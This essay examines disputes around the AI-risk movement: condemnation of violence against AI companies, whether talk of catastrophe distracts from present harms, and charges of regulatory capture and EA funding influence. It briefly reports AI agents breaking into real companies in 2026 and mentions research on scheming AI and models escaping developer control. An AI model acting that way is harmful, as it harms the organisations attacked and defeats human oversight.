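Some prominent people who warn about AI gave practical reasons against violence. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, quotes the researcher David Krueger saying that attacks "would backfire", and Nate Soares arguing that they make leaders who support the cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. A critic on X objected that condemning violence because it doesn't work is different from simply not wanting it. The objection has some force, since a practical argument would no longer hold if violence did work. In experiments by Everett and colleagues, people strongly distrusted anyone willing to hurt some people to benefit a larger number.

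But a person tempted to attack an AI company may already believe that the stakes justify it, and the practical argument is the one most likely to persuade him. That argument can't reassure everyone else. PauseAI's statement that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family, is more reassuring to them.

### Can extremists help moderates?

The radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by the presence of more extreme ones. It can be negative, if stigma by association leads the public to judge the whole movement by its extremists, or positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

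In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each, participants read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, and participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not increase support.

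Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford who studies social movements, told Duffy that there were similar cases in history, and that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. The experiments are less reassuring for PauseAI than this suggests. They measured what people said just after reading a short description, not whether a law passed or a politician agreed to a meeting. They also presented the moderates and the radicals as separate groups, so participants could easily tell them apart.

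The contrast with Stop AI's blockades might well help PauseAI, since the groups have different names and leaders and Elmore can say that she threw out Stop AI's founders. A firebombing is less likely to help if people first hear of PauseAI as the group the attacker belonged to. The dispute over the word "member" therefore matters in practice, as does the vetting of volunteers that PauseAI says it does to avoid association with extreme views.

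Public concern about AI was high in September 2026, five months after the firebomb attack, so the attack didn't discredit the worry. But over the summer AI agents had broken into real companies and the heads of AI companies had issued warnings, either of which could have hidden a modest loss of support. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, fears more attacks.

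## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from the harms AI is already causing. This is true only if those harms get less of either than they would have if nobody had talked about catastrophe, however much catastrophe itself gets.

People who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms may mean that the public worries less about those harms, that funders and researchers do less about them, or that lawmakers spend less time on them. An experiment can test how headlines affect readers' concern, but the evidence on funding, research and lawmaking is in budgets, journals and statutes. The public and lawmakers may also respond differently. Voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while a legislature spends its only AI hearing of the year on rogue machines.

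### The pause letter and the paper it cited

The dispute broke out over the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which collected 31,810 signatures, asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity.

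The first work the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

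Gebru and her co-authors overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter mentions propaganda and jobs, and it calls for companies to be liable for harm their AI causes. But it treats propaganda and unemployment mostly as future harms, and it doesn't mention the workers who filter chatbots' worst outputs or the artists whose work was used to train them.

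The letter's list of references also includes Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. If that is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

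The argument intensified after leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. In June, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislative attention. Some people warning of catastrophe did rank hypothetical harms higher. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) recounts an interviewer asking Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

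### Is attention a fixed sum?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the critics' argument step by step. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper has a connection to one side.) In slightly simpler words, it goes:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI.
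2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute almost all of this. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply, because it excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. Executives have also long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually downplayed the dangers.

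The second step has an unstated premise, that the total amount of attention is fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI each week, all on present harms. If its editors keep the total at ten and give three to extinction, present harms lose three. But if fear of extinction makes AI a bigger subject and the paper runs sixteen stories, three of them on extinction, present harms gain three. The critics don't need the total to be completely fixed, because present harms lose coverage whenever extinction takes up more space than it adds.

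The total attention available for AI's risks is closer to fixed in some settings than in others. A committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose what to discuss, while a member of the public can easily worry about both present harms and catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices conflict. Someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and abuse from training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective against that risk.

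### What headlines about extinction do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of these narratives on public attention with three online experiments in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

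Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, all five were about AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. A control group read nothing.

Participants then rated statements about what AI could do. The "capability" measure combined whether AI would cause a harm with whether it could, so participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats. The adjusted P-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large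 as the one observed, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
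| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and if anything they also made immediate harm seem more plausible. In the third experiment, people in every group thought that immediate harm was more likely than existential harm and that AI was more capable of causing it.

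One result does support the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10. The adjusted P-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that alone is a poor reason to ignore the result. The third experiment gives more reason for doubt, because it was larger and found a slight rise. Its published figures imply a true effect between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

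A more basic limitation is that ratings don't force people to choose. A participant can give every harm a nine, but a donor can't give the same thousand dollars to two charities. The first two experiments also asked for rankings and offered a petition to sign, but the article's main results are all ratings. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years, and the participants were members of the public, not ministers, editors or foundation directors. Hoes was more careful than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich, for *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the study as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether such discussion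 affects funding and regulation.

Specialists asked to choose among AI risks have not all chosen catastrophic ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let 272 experts each name three of 24 risks as their top concerns for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6%.

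### Searches and news coverage

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis that looked for signs of distraction in Google search data. Searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" rose after existential risk received a burst of publicity that spring. General excitement about AI could explain that rise, so the analyst also used a statistical model to allow for interest in AI as a whole. Of 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, two were searched for less when interest in existential risk rose (copyright and, very slightly, AI ethics), and two were searched for more (the Algorithmic Justice League and Emily Bender). For the other ten, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

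Well-known critics of present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Some may have gained them by attacking the pause letter, in which case talk of catastrophe brought them an audience. The analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, thinks each of these measures is weak. The model's results would be misleading if some unmeasured event, such as a copyright lawsuit, affected searches at the same time.

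News coverage gives little sign that talk of catastrophe has displaced discussion of present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, such as misinformation, misuse and economic or environmental harm. Catastrophe may attract less attention than other concerns, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a test of campaign messages, found that existential risk was the theme that moved people least.

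Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, once made the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that he saw no sign of distraction in policy either.

### Where the money went

Grants to organisations that work on present harms grew after the pause letter. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. Grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations plan months ahead, so they may have decided on the larger grants before the letter.

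Later commitments are harder to explain that way. In October 2025 the Omidyar Network (2025) and other foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme covering democracy, education, labour, the arts and security. The $500 million is a pledge. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the first round from the shared fund came to $8 million for chosen organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call.

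These foundations would probably not have paid for research on controlling superintelligence, and the EA donors who pay for it would probably not have funded the arts. Money is more likely to move from present harms to catastrophe within a single budget, such as that of a government research agency or an AI company. Nobody has published figures showing how often this happens.

### What researchers study

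Silva and Oduro tracked research effort by having language models classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers increased from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. At the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%, as one would expect if talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms.

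But few of the safety papers are about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or the control of AI that resists its makers. Almost three quarters concern how models work internally, attacks that expose their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, also found that much safety research addresses practical problems in existing systems. So if ethics lost ground at the big conferences, it was largely to research on how today's models work and fail.

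Silva and Oduro's stronger complaint is about whom the research leaves out. Only 11% of safety papers' abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers' abstracts, and no safety paper names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, so they also checked the papers' own wording. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem, even though some had found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English.

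The choice of words matters because AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop. Most list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. This omission is probably the critics' best evidence, but it is hard to say what the companies would have done without fears of catastrophe. Those fears led them to write the frameworks, and they might otherwise have written none.

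### Two fields that mostly ignore each other

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, so Roytburg and Miller warn that the links depend on a few people. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works, not from a divide between the fields.

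People can learn from each other's work without writing together, so citations matter too. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to assess how 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers dealt with the other field. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to it, and 95.4% of all the papers showed no real engagement with it. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field, while 59 seriously combined the two fields' concerns.

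Ethics papers were openly hostile to safety more often (1.48%) than safety papers were to ethics (0.34%). Safety authors were more likely to mention the other field politely and move on. Sorting papers into these categories takes judgement, and when the researchers scored some of the papers themselves to check the model, agreement was at first only fair to moderate. It rose after they read the model's reasoning and revised some of their own scores. The two fields engaged with each other most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. Ethics papers that attacked safety tended to doubt that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into one target, while papers that joined the fields tried to do so with safety techniques.

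The separation between AI safety and AI ethics is wasteful, since both fields study opaque models, misleading tests and weak regulation. But it is poor evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. To show that safety took researchers away from ethics, someone would have to follow individual careers and find people who switched.

### What lawmakers did with their time

Critics can point to the British government's AI summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that existing international talks and national laws were better suited to present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

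American policy fits the claim less well. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued seven months after the pause letter, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risk and, within weeks, another to protect children and suicidal users from companion chatbots, so its legislators evidently had time for both. They might still have done more about hiring software, for example, if they had not spent months on catastrophe. Only a comparison of committee hours and bills across many legislatures could show whether that is so.

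Campaigners have sometimes asked for action on present harms and future risks together. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter proposing three American policies to address present harms and emerging threats. The institute's website also carries the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, whose supporters object to AI replacing workers and concentrating power. Three years earlier, Gebru and her co-authors had accused the institute of neglecting the concentration of power.

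### The same complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction from AI think that attention to present harms distracts from the larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that AI could kill everyone, has complained that smaller problems derailed work on preventing that outcome. Some worry that companies will attract money and talent by fixing one visible fault after another while their systems become harder to control. Some also complain that American officials came to associate the word "safety" with arguments about bias and stopped listening to anyone who used it.

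The evidence that talk of present harms distracts from catastrophe is no better. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about immediate harms, but they report no effect sizes for that group's fear of extinction. The count of only 28 papers on the most extreme dangers doesn't show that everyday problems have crowded them out, because safety researchers often publish outside conferences, and nobody has shown that the people studying chatbots' weaknesses would otherwise have studied scheming.

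Newsom's veto is the clearest case of someone using other harms to argue against a law on catastrophe. One of his reasons was that the bill, which was about the largest models, left out smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He also said the bill could burden California's AI companies, and that reason may have mattered more. A year later he signed a different law on the same subject.

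Even solid proof that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, or the reverse, would not show whether the shift in attention was a mistake. If AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, some attention should move to it from smaller problems, but if the chance is negligible, that attention is wasted even if it would otherwise have gone to something trivial.

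## The charge that warnings serve those who give them

Governor Newsom worried that a law on AI catastrophe would burden California's AI companies. Other critics suspect that some AI companies want such laws, and that people warn of catastrophe because they benefit from doing so. These critics tend to treat three charges as one: that warnings advertise a product's power, that they lead to rules that shut out rivals, and that donors with an agenda pay for them. Evidence for one charge is not evidence for the others. For example, a donor who wants every AI company to slow down has no reason to help one of them beat the rest.

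| Charge | What one would see if it were true | What one would see if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise | Companies start warning once they have something to sell, and exaggerate what AI can do | People warned before they had a product, and events bear out their claims about AI's abilities |
| Warnings shut out rivals | Big AI companies back the rules, which weigh most on small ones | Big AI companies fight the rules, which exempt small ones |
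| Donors buy warnings | People change their minds after taking the money, and experts without it are unworried | People held the view beforehand, and experts without the money share it |

### Do warnings sell the product?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg pitches to Meta's investors, a pitch that people repeat when they warn that Meta's advertising controls minds.

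Vinsel accused critics of helping companies by mistake. In a podcast episode on criti-hype and AI doom, Vice explored the more cynical charge that companies spread the fears themselves. Vinsel has kept his focus on the critics. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complains that academics who denounce technology's harms often study hyped inventions that few people use yet.

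Some of what Anthropic's leaders write makes their product sound impressive. In October 2025 the co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in an essay that 404 Media quotes. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports on an essay in which Dario Amodei asked for binding rules and also called AI systems the "best tools for defending against" careless or malicious AI. A reader could take the essay as both a warning and a sales pitch.

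The timing counts against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He debated with safety researchers in 2013, eight years before he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. He could still use a sincere belief to sell something. The claims about AI's power have also held up reasonably well, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 showed.

Tobacco companies have tended to play down the dangers of their products, which also seems to count against the charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising. People who make the charge can reply that being deadly doesn't make a cigarette a better product, whereas an AI that could take over the world must be very capable. If so, AI companies should be keen to discuss dangers that make their products look powerful and reluctant to discuss faults that make them look shoddy. The break-ins don't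 help to decide whether companies behave this way, because they were both impressive and embarrassing.

Anthropic's share prospectus is weak evidence for either side. In it, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. But investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so companies normally list every risk their lawyers can think of. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, so the warning evidently didn't deter many of them, though nobody can tell whether it attracted any.

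### Do warnings shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to serve their own interests. For instance, a large company might welcome a safety test that costs $10 million because it can afford the test and a start-up can't.

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

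Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei argued that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by damaging them. This is a fair point about start-ups that build on Claude, but not about those that want to replace it. Sacks had interests of his own, since he was a venture capitalist and venture capitalists make their money from start-ups.

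The lobbying record is more useful than either man's account. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut the models down. The bill's sponsors included Encode Justice and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

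Three of the biggest developers fought a bill that exempted nearly all their small competitors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the capture charge were true. The exemption did not fully protect small companies, however, because many start-ups build on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download. Opponents argued that a company such as Meta might stop publishing its models if it could be liable for what others did with them.

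The successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it imposes the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it. Technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

Amodei gave his version of both campaigns in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) published in Chinese. He says he spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. He also says one investor threatened the company like a mafioso to make it oppose the bill outright. After reading economic theory on regulatory capture, he concluded that it happens in some industries, but that the way critics use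 the idea against AI rules makes almost no sense.

He says Anthropic had helped with a stronger draft of SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other big AI company was willing to stay neutral. If that is accurate, large companies shaped the law to suit themselves by weakening it, whereas Sacks accused a company of pushing for rules.

Amodei's more recent proposals give Sacks a better case. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own rules on every company at the frontier, and that few people outside Anthropic have welcomed them. One of the rules is a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI. If it delayed every company equally, it would help the leading companies stay ahead, but it would also hurt them, since they have the most advanced work to delay.

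### The bill that Anthropic drafted

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time AI safety advocates accused the company of serving itself, and they complained that the bill's rules were too weak.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

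Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills would have outside evaluators assess AI companies, and both would override state laws such as SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identifies these differences:

- Evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
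- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that it would not have to consider the harm of letting the model out.
- State courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so stopping one might become harder than it already was.

Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. He still thinks it reads like the work of a company protecting itself from a hostile government. That would be a more familiar kind of regulatory capture, in which a firm tries to write lenient rules for itself. It doesn't fit Sacks's theory well, because a company hoping to drive out small rivals would want strict, expensive audits.

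Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft bill put an existing proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so choosing this one as a starting point was a very bad sign. Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

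Amodei later took responsibility for the draft. In the post that 凤凰网科技 carried, he says he hadn't read it, that it overrode too much state law, and that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill. But he defends making the government go to court. He thinks an agency that can block any model it likes may become careless and approve too much, while one that has to justify its decisions will be more rigorous. That may be true, and a company could learn it from experience. But it isn't a reason for the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of releasing it.

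### Do donors buy the warnings?

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy staff in Washington by funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes *Politico*'s finding that Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks, including the RAND Corporation and a centre at Georgetown University.

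The word "infiltrates" makes an ordinary practice sound sinister. For decades, outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress, and two months later *Politico* reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund another set of AI fellows there. The money can affect policy even if none of the fellows is corrupt, because a donor can pay people who already share its views to work where lawmakers will hear them. Horizon's fellows may have worried about AI all along, but that is only a partial defence.

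The funding also makes it harder to count independent opinions. A senator's aide who hears the same warning from three think tanks may take it for three separate judgements, even though one donor chose to fund them all. But EA money can't explain why Geoffrey Hinton is worried, and EA donors aren't alone in paying for safety research. AlgorithmWatch, which criticises such spending, notes that OpenAI has funded work on controlling superhuman AI, and that governments and companies back a British programme on alignment.

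Open Philanthropy's reported $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 bought influence more directly, because it came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. The funder disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher. Open Philanthropy hoped to make a leading AI company more careful. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

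Whether EA donors outspend the industry depends on what one counts. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million, but that money paid for research on AI systems, not for persuading officials. The tens of millions for think tanks are a fairer comparison with industry lobbying. Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects, so the think-tank money amounts to perhaps a few years of Meta's lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported less than $3 million. Industry spending has grown since then. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and executives, and Anthropic has funded opposition to it. EA donors have had enough money to be prominent in a small policy field, but they have come nowhere near monopolizing access to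 lawmakers.

### The opposite complaint

Critics such as Sacks think money makes the movement's warnings louder. But if Williams is right that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, its money and friendships are softening those warnings.

There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic and effective altruism are close. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, and Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who liked its promises about safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied $500 million of that sum. People also move between effective altruist organisations and Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes giving up a senior research post at the funder to help design Claude's character. He showed the essay to both organisations' press teams before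 publishing it, though he says he was speaking only for himself.

The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes a tension in trying to make AI safer through the companies that are making it more capable. Donors who took this approach hoped that people who cared about safety would have a say when it mattered. Much of that hope now depends on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, cites a former employee who doubts that the trust has any meaningful power, although it can formally delay or stop the release of a model.

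Close ties to AI companies have not kept everyone from criticizing them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its offices. Moskovitz, one of its first investors, said that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Williams's complaint describes EA's institutions and their funding better than it describes everyone who has worked in or around them.

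### What the share sale could do to EA's money

Critics expect Anthropic's IPO to make effective altruism much richer. Torres predicts "billions and billions of dollars" for the movement. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) worries about the new billionaires and multimillionaires on Anthropic's staff who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

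Not all of that will go to EA causes, and some early EA-linked money is no longer available. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its stake in 2024 to repay creditors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The value of any gift will also depend on the share price. Within nine days of the first day's close, the company's value had fallen from $1.76 trillion towards $1 trillion, a level at which donated shares would be worth 43% less.

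The new money gives its recipients a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic. Suppose a safety charity holds $100 million of Anthropic shares, and Congress is considering a law that would cut their price by a tenth. If the law passed, the charity would lose $10 million. Selling the shares immediately would remove that conflict, but the charity might still hope for more gifts from the same donors. These incentives are a stronger reason to expect timid criticism of Anthropic than exaggerated warnings about AI in general. Anyone funded this way should disclose it when commenting on laws that affect Anthropic.

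### When a motive should lower trust

Someone who gains from giving a warning can still be right, just as a smoke alarm salesman can be right that a house is on fire. The gain is a reason to check the evidence before believing the warning, but not a reason to ignore it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a speaker's motive should matter. A listener thinks an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Its maker profits from sounding alarmed, and would issue a warning 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 80% if it were safe. The maker's warning should raise the listener's estimate of danger only from 50% to 53%. An engineer who would lose money by speaking out might do so 30% of the time if the system were dangerous and 5% if it were safe, so the engineer's warning should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. The maker's motive makes its warning nearly worthless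 as evidence, but gives the listener no reason to lower the estimate below 50%.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, as when a company describes a model it hasn't released or predicts how a law would work in practice. Motive matters much less for a public argument or a break-in that the victim has confirmed. Listeners can also give more weight to a company's claim that AI is dangerous than to its claim that its own AI is the safe one, because the second claim is more obviously in the company's interest.

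Amodei admits that Anthropic has biases, but asks critics not to dismiss its views by reflex because, from training and releasing models, it knows things that outsiders don't. Both points are reasonable. He says he supports giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would let people check such claims without having to judge his motives. The self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft would have been much less useful for this.

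Some people who warn about AI have little to gain financially. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received his shares, and more than a hundred million people read his explanation within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) dismisses the idea that Coxon was an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work. Goertzel, who has long worked on building AGI himself, says that Coxon feared AI before joining the industry and that an EA network helped him get attention, but accepts that the fear seems heartfelt.

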